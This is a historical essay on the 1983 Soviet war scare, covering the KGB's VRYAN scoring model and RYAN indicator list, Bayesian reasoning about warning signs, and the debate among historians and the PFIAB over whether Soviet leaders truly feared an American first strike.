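Soviet leaders also received an estimate from a computer model that the PFIAB report calls VRYAN, where the added V stands for "surprise". While the officers in London looked for signs that the United States had decided to attack, the model estimated whether the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt an American attack.

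KGB specialists developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979, after telling the Politburo that they could no longer assess the balance of power without one. It reportedly held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

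The programmers set the combined power of the United States at 100. They considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and would have preferred 70. If the Soviet score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. KGB analysts at first expected technological progress to raise it, but by 1984 it had dropped to 45. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month.

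The analysts worked on the premise that the United States might be inclined to launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive overall superiority. The model could not test this premise, because its scores counted as warnings only if the premise was true. Weak Soviet technological progress would lower the score just as a larger American arsenal would, and either would count as a step towards war. An analyst who accepted the premise had no need to ask whether American talk of superiority also revealed first-strike intent, since he already assumed that superiority would lead to that intent.

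The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board could not establish how much the model influenced the Politburo. The model had no apparent link to military plans, and the board found no evidence that the leadership had prepared any response to a low score. One sentence in the declassified text mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors removed its opening words, so readers cannot tell whether it describes a plan, a proposal or a rumour. The board suspected that the model influenced the top leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers and would have respected a numerical score.

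That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. Jones and colleagues think the board's details probably came from Gordievsky, who had said elsewhere that a large model of this kind was in the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB. Some such model probably existed, since KGB analysts used a program for their 1981 estimate, but the scores and thresholds are less certain.

### What the KGB had in place by October 1983

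RYAN looks less imposing in the Stasi's files. On 9 February 1983, the same month as the London instruction, Mielke thanked the new KGB chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, for a catalogue of "surprise criteria". Chebrikov replied that the work was "not yet definitely finalized".

RYAN was still unsettled when Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, visited East Berlin at the start of October 1983, five weeks before Able Archer 83. According to the Stasi's *Notes on Statements made by Comrade Colonel General Kryuchkov* (1983), he told his hosts that Reagan "aims at achieving strategic superiority", and then discussed countries from Britain to Afghanistan without suggesting that an attack was near. When the East Germans asked about RYAN, he answered, "No central or principled decisions have been made yet," according to the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983).

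Kryuchkov's staff had filled seven binders with ideas. Foreign intelligence had to work out from thousands of possible signs whether a war could start in six months or a year. Kryuchkov did not know where the KGB would put the centre that would assess the reports. So far only some stations abroad, including Bonn, had received a few assignments, and they were reporting every two weeks. He hoped for a decision on the whole concept around the end of the year.

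Kryuchkov may have withheld some information. He said the KGB kept its undercover work in West Germany out of the documents for secrecy, and part of his answer concerned a joint scheme for the whole Warsaw Pact. But Chebrikov had given much the same account in February, and the following summer the KGB was still designing the office that would do the work. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* describes RYAN as the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in Soviet history, but if it was, it became so only after Able Archer 83.

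An unfinished system like this would have been a weak basis for a decision to attack. It also had fewer safeguards against error, because reports were arriving in Moscow every two weeks before the office that was supposed to judge them existed.

### The catalogue of 292 signs

That office opened in July 1984 as a new division in the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate. Markus Wolf, who headed East German foreign intelligence, described the plans in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (1984), which covers talks with the KGB general Lev Shapkin. The KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN, 50 of them in the new division. About 15 people would take turns watching the indicators in pairs, day and night.

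The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* dates the KGB's full catalogue of indicators to 26 November 1984, a year after Able Archer 83. The list eventually covered 292 signs in politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. They included activity in the White House car park and the treatment of the most important documents in the US National Archives. Some reflected how the Warsaw Pact would have prepared for war, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering large numbers of cattle. East German officers also watched for prominent people or their relatives who suddenly moved house.

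In February 1985 Mielke made the search the "absolute priority" of his whole ministry. By 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 signs, at least partly, but neither they nor the KGB had an agent who could report an American decision to launch. Mielke also wanted to look for other ways a war might begin, especially a crisis in Central Europe, but Moscow stayed focused on a surprise attack against the Soviet Union.

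Nate Jones of the National Security Archive finds the full catalogue more sensible than the short list from 1983. The watchers had, for example, identified the two aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. Fischer calls the whole approach an anachronism, suited to an age in which states needed weeks to mobilize, and suspects that its designers were reusing the lessons of 1941. Their views, published side by side in the collection by Schaefer and colleagues, are closer than they seem. Many of the individual signs were worth watching, but Fischer found no evidence that the two services had ranked or weighted them, or decided how many had to appear together to indicate war.

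### Why the design could produce alarm

The first weakness was that officers abroad, as Gordievsky recalled, had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". In what he called a vicious circle, Moscow was then "duly alarmed by what they reported and demanded more".

Suppose an officer using his own judgment reports a suspicious sign in 50% of two-week periods before an attack and 5% of ordinary ones. His reports are ten times more likely when an attack is coming, so they are worth reading. If headquarters orders him to report every item on a list, whether or not he finds it suspicious, he will report something in nearly every period, and his reports will be almost useless as warnings. An analyst in Moscow who forgets the order may still take them seriously.

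The second weakness was that many of the signs occur in exercises as well as in preparations for war. Moscow's catalogue included large-scale exercises. It also included moving troops by heavy transport aircraft, issuing protective clothing against nuclear and chemical weapons, and transmitting orders to use nuclear weapons, all of which NATO practised.

The earlier example of a boasting rival used Bayes's rule. A sign that is L times likelier when an attack is coming than when it is not changes the probability of attack from p to

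p × L / (1 − p + p × L).

Take an analyst who starts at 1 in 1,000. All the numbers are invented.

| What the analyst receives | L | Probability of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A sign that is just as likely in an exercise | 1 | 0.1% |
| A sign ten times likelier before an attack | 10 | about 1% |
| A weak sign, wrongly treated as a hundred times likelier | 100 | about 9% |
| One sign of strength 10, reported by three stations and counted three times | 1,000 | about 50% |

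Even a good sign leaves an attack very unlikely, because attacks are so rare. Overrating a weak sign raises the estimate ninetyfold, but only to 9 per cent, far below any of Ellsberg's thresholds. Counting the same news three times is much more dangerous. If stations in London, Bonn and Oslo all report the same NATO exercise, Moscow has only one piece of evidence, but an analyst who multiplies 10 by 10 by 10 will reach 50 per cent, the threshold given earlier for a leader who feared decapitation.

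The list was so long that some signs would probably appear even when no one was planning a war. If each of the 292 signs had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, about 15 would appear in a typical one. Analysts would need good records of ordinary fortnights to know whether 15 was unusually high, and Fischer thought the Soviet services had little or no experience of warning intelligence.

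The KGB's belief that an attack might be hidden behind manoeuvres made matters worse, though it was not foolish. If four out of five attacks would come under cover of an exercise, and exercises fill one week in five, the start of an exercise makes an attack four times as likely, raising a 0.1 per cent chance to 0.4 per cent. But once the analyst has allowed for the exercise, its troop flights and simulated launch orders are no further evidence of an attack, since they would happen anyway. An officer working through a checklist could easily count each of them as new evidence.

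Two weeks without signs of attack gave little reassurance either. Shapkin told the East Germans that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a decision to attack might not produce every sign on the list. He concluded that the list should contain only measures indispensable to an attack. This was good advice, but it came in August 1984, and the list was still very long three months later.

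### Doubters inside the Warsaw Pact

Wolf later became the best-known critic of RYAN. In his 1997 memoirs, he wrote that his Soviet partners "had become obsessed with the danger of a nuclear missile attack" and that he had found these war games "a burdensome waste of time". But he wrote this after the Cold War was lost, when he had his own reputation to protect. At the time he carried out the orders, and his book leaves out the East German version of the programme. According to Fischer, he probably expected nobody would ever see the programme's records.

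Wolf's 1984 note records a warning that Soviet computer projects might never be completed. Jones has quoted this as a snide comment by Wolf, but the note attributes it to Shapkin, the KGB's own expert, during a tour of East German computing. Shapkin also spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived" by the large number of signs, and he asked for clear-headedness about the whole subject. The best evidence of doubt from the time therefore comes from a KGB expert who wanted to repair the programme, not end it.

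Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, called RYAN "an atavism of the Cold War" and a kind of window dressing, which produced regular reports that no given country intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Such reports would have calmed their readers, which is hard to reconcile with the vicious circle of alarm that Gordievsky described. The two men may be describing different years. The surviving monthly summaries begin in August 1986, and they distinguish exercises from preparations for war. In 1987 they described NATO's nuclear consultations during that year's Able Archer as taking place "in the context of the exercise". No such report from November 1983 has come to light.

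Reporting under RYAN continued long after the fear of attack had faded. In September 1987, the KGB sent its allies a report on plans to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, but its title still referred to indicators of a sudden nuclear missile attack. The last monthly summary in the East German files dates from April 1989. According to the Wilson Center, the reports ended in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

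## The case that Soviet leaders feared a first strike

Nate Jones and his colleagues at the National Security Archive argue that senior people in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a Western first strike to varying degrees, and that their fear made war by miscalculation more likely. Even the historians who take the war scare most seriously do not think that everyone in Moscow expected war, and the National Security Archive grants that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch in November 1983. Christopher Andrew and Oleg Gordievsky made much the same argument in 1991, drawing on Gordievsky's years in the KGB. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had reached a similar view in 1990, in a report that stayed secret until 2015.

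### From talk of winning to fear of attack

On this account, Soviet leaders put American words and American weapons together and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The Americans say that a nuclear war can be won.
2. They are building what they would need to win one.
3. These weapons make most sense if the Americans use them first.
4. So an attack may come.

The list is a reconstruction that combines steps from different Soviet leaders, but they stated each step in their own words, sometimes in closed meetings.

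According to the National Security Archive, Andropov told Warsaw Pact leaders in January 1983 that the Reagan administration did not hide that its new missiles were "actually intended for future wars". He said this was the source of the doctrines of "rational" and "limited" nuclear war, and of the claims that a country could survive and win a long one. A reader of American newspapers might have expected the missiles to follow from the doctrines instead. Andropov seems to have taken both as signs of one plan.

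A month later Marshal Ogarkov cited an American "defense directive" for the budget years from 1984, evidently the leaked Defense Guidance, as proof of "how far the 'hawks' have gone". He was also pressing for more advanced Soviet weapons, so he had a reason to make the American plan sound as alarming as possible. GRU analysts had no public to impress when they wrote to their own chief, General Ivashutin, in October 1980, before Reagan was elected. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, they described Carter's Directive 59 as a way of making American forces readier for a sudden pre-emptive strike, although Carter had meant it to convince Soviet planners that they could not win a nuclear war.

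Andropov made the second step of the argument in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, in his reply to the missile-shield speech of March 1983. He conceded that a layman might find the idea attractive, since the president spoke of defence. But he wrote that the United States would go on improving its offensive forces "at full tilt", with the aim of acquiring a first-strike capability. Reagan himself had raised the same objection to pairing a shield with offensive weapons in his speech. Soviet analysts had already drawn a similar conclusion about the MX, the Trident D-5 and the planned stealth bomber. The board thought the analysts saw these weapons as more powerful than the United States needed to deter an attack, and inferred that it was building a force to strike first. In 1982, Theodore Draper had applied the same test to Weinberger's plans.

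Ustinov gave the best evidence for the third step. In October 1983 he told the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers in East Berlin that the missiles due in Western Europe were the means for a "decapitation strike". He said they were part of a strategy "to reach superiority over the Warsaw Pact countries" and to carry out a nuclear first strike. No other surviving statement by a Soviet leader links superiority to attack so directly.

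Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Central Committee on defence, explained this reasoning more fully to an American interviewer in 1992. He pointed out that the Pershing II could not reach most Soviet missiles, so its only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. And if war broke out in Germany, NATO would have to fire the missiles before advancing Warsaw Pact troops captured them, which made the Pershing II useful mainly at the start of a war. The argument fits the cruise missiles less well because they would have needed more than two hours to reach Moscow, though Ustinov put them in the same class.

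Soviet officers would have found the third step easy because they planned in a similar way. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986) described a Soviet doctrine that the first massed nuclear strike would bring a decisive and potentially war-winning advantage. General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff recalled that in the Zapad 83 exercise, Soviet forces practised attacking as soon as they had reliable word that the enemy's leaders had decided to attack. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told the American interviewer John Hines in 1993 that the United States had planned to strike first in a crisis because its analysts had found that this would greatly reduce the damage it suffered. Hines, who was working for the Pentagon, conceded that American analysts had done such studies.

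According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet military experts assumed in all their strategic models that NATO would strike first. If planners had long made that assumption routinely, its appearance in their work in 1983 is weak evidence of how frightened they were that year.

Soviet speakers were least sure of the fourth step. At the January meeting Andropov said it was difficult to tell American "blackmail" from "a genuine readiness to take the final step". Sergei Tarasenko, a senior Foreign Ministry official, recalled that a deputy minister showed him a paper in which the KGB reported that the United States had prepared for a first strike and might begin with Soviet command centres. According to the board, officers at KGB headquarters generally agreed that the United States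 might attack if it became markedly stronger than the Soviet Union, but many KGB specialists on America and military affairs doubted some of Andropov's views.

There is much better evidence that Soviet leaders feared an attack once the United States was far enough ahead than that they feared an imminent one. Marshal Akhromeyev told the *Washington Post* reporter Don Oberdorfer in 1990 that in 1983 he had thought the United States was seeking world supremacy and might start a war as a result, but that he had felt no immediate threat of war. Andropov had told Mielke in 1981 that Washington hoped to reach "checkmate" without fighting. In Ellsberg's terms, a leader with this longer-term fear expects waiting to leave him much worse off but does not necessarily think an imminent attack is likely. This fear was still dangerous, because a leader who expects to lose a lot by waiting has a lower threshold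 for striking first. RYAN's officers, however, had orders to look for signs of an imminent attack.

### What Andropov told his visitors

Much of the case depends on Andropov, who headed the KGB when the search for signs of attack began and led the country when the scare reached its height. In January 1983 he met Hans-Jochen Vogel, then the Social Democrats' candidate for West German chancellor. When Vogel assured him that Washington did not want war, Andropov answered that the man at the nuclear button could be a drunken American sergeant or a drug addict, and that the Americans had sometimes fired rockets at flocks of geese.

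In June 1983 Andropov spent 80 minutes with Averell Harriman, who had been American ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War and negotiated with Stalin. According to Harriman's notes, published by the National Security Archive (2013), Andropov alluded to nuclear war four times in a short statement and said that the Reagan administration might be moving towards "the dangerous 'red line'". Harriman concluded that Andropov had "a real worry that we could come into conflict through miscalculation". Few Americans had more experience judging Soviet leaders, though Harriman disliked Reagan's rhetoric and had told the secretary of state, George Shultz, so before the trip.

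The case requires fear of a planned attack, but both conversations were about accident and miscalculation. Someone who worries about a drunken sergeant does not necessarily believe that the president plans to attack. The two fears are related, though, since mutual fear in Schelling's model starts from such chances of madness or accident.

In August, Andropov told a visiting delegation of Democratic senators that he doubted the United States would permit anyone to achieve superiority over it, and that the Soviet Union would not tolerate another country's superiority either. This is the clearest sign that he regarded American superiority as a danger however Washington meant to use it.

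Andropov had another reason to alarm his visitors. He was trying to stop the new missiles, and on 4 August he told the Politburo to use every means that might get NATO's governments and parliaments to obstruct them. The National Security Archive considers whether Soviet leaders were afraid or making propaganda and answers "both". That is reasonable, since a leader frightened by the missiles would have campaigned harder against them. But his warnings to Western politicians are weak evidence of fear, because he would have given them whether he was frightened or not.

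Anatoly Dobrynin is a better witness. He was the Soviet ambassador in Washington for more than two decades, and he wrote his memoirs after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, when he had no missile campaign to support. He judged that none of the general secretaries he had worked for believed an attack could come unexpectedly at any moment, with the "probable exception" of Andropov. Dobrynin recalled Andropov telling him in a very private conversation that Reagan was unpredictable and that one should expect anything from him.

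Dobrynin's testimony gives the case limited support. He was certain only that Andropov, "while still head of the KGB" (before May 1982), had believed the United States was preparing for war, and he named nobody else. A fear held by one man could still have been decisive, because few people could order a launch. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that on short warning the authority probably lay with the general secretary and the defence minister, who in 1983 were Andropov and Ustinov, and in an extreme case with the general secretary alone.

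### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

If the fear was real, it should have changed what Soviet forces did. The best-known possible example is the destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 on 1 September 1983. The airliner had strayed over Soviet territory by mistake while an American reconnaissance aircraft was flying a parallel route nearby, watching for a Soviet missile test. Jones (2019), in *Is the Possibility of a Third World War Real?*, quotes a declassified National Security Agency history in which an agency historian found "no question" that Soviet ground controllers thought they were tracking a second reconnaissance aircraft. The historian disagreed with Reagan's officials, who had insisted that nobody could mistake a Boeing 747 for the smaller 707.

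The same historian connected the shooting to the American naval flights over Zeleny that April. He wrote that, given the paranoia since then, it was "unthinkable" that Soviet forces would let another intruder pass without acting. On this view, American probes made Soviet commanders suspicious enough to shoot down an airliner. This resembles Schelling's spiral of ever more sensitive warning systems.

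The date of Andropov's order to shoot down intruders is uncertain. One National Security Archive collection dates it to after the April overflight, but the Archive's earlier collection, from 2013, summarized an article by Fischer as placing the order after the airliner's destruction, in response to another American intrusion. Both collections rely on the same article. If the later date is right, the order cannot explain why the airliner was shot down, although the general suspicion still might.

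In April 1978, before the war scare, a Soviet fighter fired on another Korean airliner that had strayed over the Kola Peninsula, killing two passengers and forcing it to land. Mistaking an airliner for a spy plane is also different from mistaking it for the start of a nuclear war. The 1983 shootdown shows a nervous force assuming the worst about a doubtful radar track, as it had in calmer times.

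Reagan called the Soviet shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 a "crime against humanity". On 28 September Andropov falsely described the flight as a "sophisticated provocation" by American special services, and wrote that recent events had dispelled any illusion that the administration's policy might improve. According to press reports that the board cited, Soviet officials had concluded that Washington engineered the incident to ensure that the new missiles went to Europe. If they believed this, they were by then ready to interpret almost anything as part of an American plan. But they may only have been covering up a blunder, and the published record does not settle which explanation is correct.

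Ordinary people were certainly afraid. The Ukrainian KGB secretly reported that some citizens compared the situation with 1939 to 1941. But Soviet radio and television had been warning them of war several times a day.

### The board's review of 1989 and 1990

The fullest official statement of the case began with a letter that Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots sent in January 1989, as he was retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Perroots, who had been the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe during Able Archer 83, criticized the way American intelligence had treated the war scare. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the State Department published a transcription of the letter in 2021 and then deleted it from its official history.

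One of the letter's recipients was the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders with access to secret intelligence. Over the following year the board read hundreds of documents, including the intelligence community's successive estimates, and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Anne Armstrong chaired the board, and Nina Stewart, a staff member, reportedly wrote most of its report. Jones and colleagues call the report the only study whose writers had access to all American intelligence files on both NATO's actions and the Soviet response.

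The board set out three explanations of Soviet behaviour. Soviet leaders might have been using propaganda to stop the new missiles and divide NATO. Factions in the Kremlin might have exaggerated the American threat in a struggle for power, or to excuse the state of the economy. Or the leaders might really have believed that the United States was seeking decisive superiority "in order, possibly, to launch a nuclear first strike".

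The board found "a genuine belief among key members of the Soviet leadership" that the United States was seeking a superiority that might prompt a sudden attack. Later accounts tend to omit the finding's qualifiers, "key members", "possibly" and "might". The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, for instance, said that Moscow thought the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead.

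One of the board's main reasons for thinking the fear was real was that Soviet leaders had expressed it in classified orders and closed speeches as well as in newspapers. If the scare was pure propaganda, they must have intended some of those secrets to leak. American analysts had rejected this idea in a July 1985 estimate, because a government that plants a secret for a spy to pass on cannot control when the spy reports it or what the report says.

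The KGB's orders to its officers are strong evidence that Soviet leaders feared a first strike, but speeches to allies are weaker. When Ustinov addressed the defence ministers in October 1983, Moscow was preparing to put new missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and he needed those governments to agree that the danger was serious.

The board's other main reason was that the Soviet military preparations were burdensome. The navy ordered submarines under repair to be ready to launch within 48 hours instead of eight days. In 1983 the government raised military procurement by 5 to 10 per cent and cut the production of civil aircraft by about 14 per cent in favour of military transports. A plant at Chelyabinsk made tank chassis for the first time since the Second World War. The army also stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in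 1968. William Casey, the director of central intelligence, had told Reagan in June 1984 that such measures, unlike political bluster, required sacrifices, which gave the Soviet alarm "a dimension of genuineness".

Casey's argument refutes the idea that the whole scare was staged, but it is weaker evidence that anyone thought an attack was close. A general staff that expected the balance to turn against it over the next decade would also want more tanks and quicker submarines. The board did not try to match American operations with Soviet reactions one by one, but it recommended that someone else do so. That comparison might have shown what prompted the Soviet measures.

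The board most severely criticised the reasoning of American analysts. In the 1984 estimate, analysts had flatly denied that Soviet leaders saw a real danger of imminent conflict, although the board believed American intelligence knew very little at the time about how the Kremlin made decisions. Analysts and officials knew that the United States was not going to start a third world war, and the board thought they had made "an especially grave error" by assuming that Soviet leaders knew this too. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told the board that he had found it hard to believe the Soviets were afraid because he knew how preposterous an American attack would be. When the British ambassador took his government's worries to the State Department, the department's intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical briefing meant, in its official's words, to "discourage the British".

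This criticism applies fully to McFarlane's reasoning. He knew American intentions from the inside, while Soviet leaders had to infer them from speeches, missiles and aircraft at the border. Jervis had described the same failure of empathy in 1978. But the flaw in McFarlane's reasoning does not show that the fear was real, and the analysts had other reasons for doubt.

The board also argued that Washington should have been careful even if it thought propaganda the most likely explanation, because ignoring a real fear would do much more harm than respecting a sham one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts put the chance that the fear was real at 25 per cent. Ignoring a real fear would do 10 units of harm, through a provocative exercise, and respecting a sham one would do 1 unit, through needless restraint. The expected harm is then 2.5 units from ignoring the fear and 0.75 from respecting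 it. With these numbers, restraint is the better policy whenever the chance that the fear is real exceeds about 9 per cent.

The calculation supports restraint but does not settle whether Andropov was afraid. The board offered its account as a plausible interpretation of "a sizable, but incomplete, body of evidence". It had interviewed no Soviet officials and relied heavily on Gordievsky and intercepted communications. It urged the government to question Soviet and East European officials while it could.

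Some of the evidence that has appeared since fits the board's view. Andropov's speech of January 1983 and Ustinov's of that October both survive in East German military files, which Western historians could not read until after the Cold War. The evidence for these speeches does not depend on Gordievsky. Interviews with Soviet officers fit the board's view less well. Several remembered great tension in 1983 but did not remember expecting an attack.

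## The case that Moscow did not expect an attack

Historians who doubt that Moscow feared an attack rely heavily on Soviet officers who remembered a tense year but did not expect war. Simon Miles, Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny argue that Soviet leaders never believed Able Archer 83 was cover for a nuclear strike and never considered striking first. These historians still have to explain why Soviet leaders talked so much about war. One explanation is that the leaders largely orchestrated the alarm to turn Western publics against NATO's new missiles and to get more effort from Soviet citizens. Another is that the leaders were really worried, but about American superiority, which Washington could use to dictate terms without fighting.

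### Three kinds of fear

Soviet leaders could have feared the United States in several ways, and evidence of one kind of fear is often mistaken for evidence of another. Fear of attack is the belief that the United States may strike soon. Fear of coercion is the belief that it will use its superiority to extract concessions without a war. Fear of a future first-strike capability is the belief that it will one day be able to destroy most of the Soviet means of retaliation, whatever it intends now.

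| | What a leader with this fear would do | A Soviet example |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of attack | Put forces on alert, disperse them, look for signs of a decision to strike | The KGB's instruction to its London station, February 1983 |
| Fear of coercion | Match the rival's weapons, divide its alliance, refuse to bargain under pressure | Andropov's "checkmate" remark, July 1981 |
| Fear of a future first-strike capability | Protect or add weapons, and try to stop the rival's new ones | Andropov's reply to the missile-shield speech, March 1983 |

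In Ellsberg's formula, only fear of attack raises p, the probability that the rival is about to strike. Fear of coercion and fear of a future first-strike capability raise C, the loss from waiting when no attack comes. With the invented losses used earlier, A = 80 and B = 100, a leader who expects to lose 40 from American pressure has a threshold of (80 − 40)/(100 − 40), or about 0.67, instead of 0.8. He is somewhat readier to strike, but if he puts the chance of an imminent attack at 1 per cent, he is still far below the threshold. Coercion alone would justify an attack only if he expected to lose more by being coerced than by fighting a nuclear war.

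These distinctions weaken some of the best evidence that Moscow feared an attack. When Ustinov spoke of a "decapitation strike" in October 1983, he was describing missiles that had not yet arrived. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, makes a related point in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), an exchange of letters with Nate Jones. He argues that an American surprise attack would have begun with Pershing IIs, and that the first of these became operational only in December 1983, after the exercise. He does not mention submarine missiles, which could also have reached their targets quickly. Still, a general who reasoned as Ustinov did had more reason to fear an attack in 1984 than in the second week of November 1983.

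### The alarm as a campaign

Moscow had a reason to frighten people in the autumn of 1983, because the West German parliament had not yet voted on NATO's new missiles. According to an *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the Kremlin waged a propaganda war in Western Europe and at home, covertly promoted the peace movement, and claimed that a conflict might break out if NATO installed the missiles. Soviet prestige was also at stake. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) reports that Soviet officials had assured their Warsaw Pact allies that they would prevent the deployment.

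Talk of an American threat was also useful at home, where it could explain shortages and support calls for harder work. The Stasi (1981) record of Andropov's conversation with Mielke that July begins with a long account of Soviet economic troubles. Output had grown by 3.9 per cent in the first half of the year instead of the planned 4.5 per cent, and Soviet shoes and textiles went unsold because people preferred imports. Andropov said that without its military spending the country could solve all its other problems in two or three years. But he was speaking privately to an ally who needed no persuading, so he may well have believed in the threat.

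John McMahon, the acting head of the CIA, wrote early in 1984 that Soviet leaders had previously used international tension to mobilise their people. According to the CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report*, most participants at an intelligence meeting compared the talk of war with Soviet campaigns of the 1920s and of the late 1940s and early 1950s, which they thought had been mainly manipulative, but one participant disagreed strongly.

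American intelligence agencies made their fullest case that Moscow did not expect an attack in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (May 1984), called the 1984 estimate here. They considered whether the Soviet talk and manoeuvres were a reaction to American exercises, an attempt to hide preparations for a Soviet attack, or the result of weak leadership that let hardliners have their way. They rejected the last two explanations. They concluded that the Soviet Union was trying to speak "with a louder voice" through a controlled display of force, and that there was a "very low probability" that its top leaders were seriously worried about an imminent nuclear war.

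Those who argued that Moscow did not expect an attack gave several reasons. The Soviet Union had not readied its forces as a whole for combat, although some air units had gone on alert. Its diplomatic messages were uncompromising but neither frightened nor belligerent. It had also avoided trouble at sea, keeping quiet when one of its attack submarines was disabled off the American coast in November 1983 and doing nothing provocative when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua in March 1984. Soviet leaders also knew that the American build-up was far from complete.

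The lack of general readiness is the best evidence that Moscow did not expect an attack. The calm diplomatic messages are weaker evidence, since a government that expected an attack would not necessarily tell the attacker so. Avoiding incidents at sea fits fear as well as calm, because a government that thought war was close would have had even more reason to keep a damaged submarine out of the news.

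The analysts also had to explain secret reports, including Gordievsky's, that Soviet officials were genuinely frightened. They thought the propaganda had "reverberated" through the Soviet security services and come back to the West through human sources. It was quite possible, they wrote, that the campaign had made the military and the security services anxious while the leaders stayed calm. This is plausible, but it let the analysts dismiss almost any spy's report of fear as a product of the campaign. Only a source close to the top leaders could have tested it. The analysts' main judgment began "We believe strongly", although the estimate listed the leaders' current state of mind, the Kremlin's decision-making and the Soviet reading of American exercises among the subjects on which they had inadequate information.

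Miles (2021) reaches much the same view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, with later evidence. He argues that Soviet leaders deliberately created much of the atmosphere of war to build hostility to the missiles. He quotes Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, a senior foreign policy aide in the Kremlin, who said, "we scared our own people." He also cites Andropov's talk with Vice President George Bush in November 1982, in which Andropov said that the two sides might "scold each other in the press" but had to act as "sober-minded and normal people" on specific matters.

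Aleksandrov-Agentov was well placed to know, so his remark is good evidence that the leadership caused much of the public's fear, but it is not evidence of what the leaders themselves believed. Andropov's comment to Bush shows that he distinguished public abuse from private business, but he made it a year before the exercise, in his first days as leader, when he hoped for better relations.

Miles also says that Reagan judged the matter correctly. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Reagan's former national security adviser Robert McFarlane recalled in 1988 that the president had seen two possible explanations for Gordievsky's reports. Soviet leaders might be paranoid, which Washington could not allow to trouble it, or they might be faking fear to intimidate the United States. Miles argues only for the second explanation, but Reagan concluded that the United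 States should carry on in either case.

Reagan's writing at the time does not quite match McFarlane's recollection. On 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that fear of attack had made the Soviets "so paranoid" that Washington should assure them it had no such plans. He was still undecided the following March, when he planned to ask his ambassador in Moscow, from an index card that Jones found, whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether it was all "huffing and puffing". No record of the ambassador's answer has turned up.

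A government may also exaggerate a danger that it thinks is real. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence in 1983, later thought that the Soviets had not been "crying wolf". He accepted that they might not have expected an imminent attack, but thought they had believed the situation was very dangerous. Propaganda about a threat can also make officials fear it more, through the vicious circle that Gordievsky described in the KGB.

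A Soviet contact told Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, of "growing paranoia" among officials who were "literally obsessed by fear of war". Matlock nevertheless concluded that the leadership was "not overly nervous about the immediate prospect" of armed confrontation. Both accounts could be true if the fear was common among officials but weaker at the top, as the 1984 estimate had suggested.

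### What the leaders knew and did in November 1983

The argument against a near-disaster does not assume that Soviet leaders were insincere in public. Mastny's *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009) and Kramer's 2013 essay, whose German title calls the episode a "non-crisis", drew on archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries. Miles extended this work and found that historians who had used Eastern archives were much less alarmed about the exercise than those who relied on Western ones.

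Part of his evidence is how much Warsaw Pact officers knew. NATO held Able Archer every year, and in September 1983 the East German defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, told his party leader that the autumn exercises would be much like earlier ones. The Czechoslovak military intelligence report on those exercises gave Able Archer 83 little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. General Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff recalled that his colleagues listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order.

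One of Miles's most quoted documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the quoted sentence is not a direct comment on Able Archer 83. East German officers wrote that the rehearsal of nuclear escalation followed from the exercise's objectives and did not reflect "NATO's actual assessment of the international situation", but the title of their paper refers to Wintex/Cimex 83, a different NATO exercise. Miles explains in a footnote that Warsaw Pact analysts regularly treated the two exercises together, and he may be right.

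The East German and Czechoslovak files also show only what Moscow's allies thought. Miles admits that the files are an imperfect substitute for the closed Russian archives and that the Warsaw Pact's intelligence services often shared information badly. An officer in Prague could therefore be calm about an exercise that worried somebody in the Kremlin.

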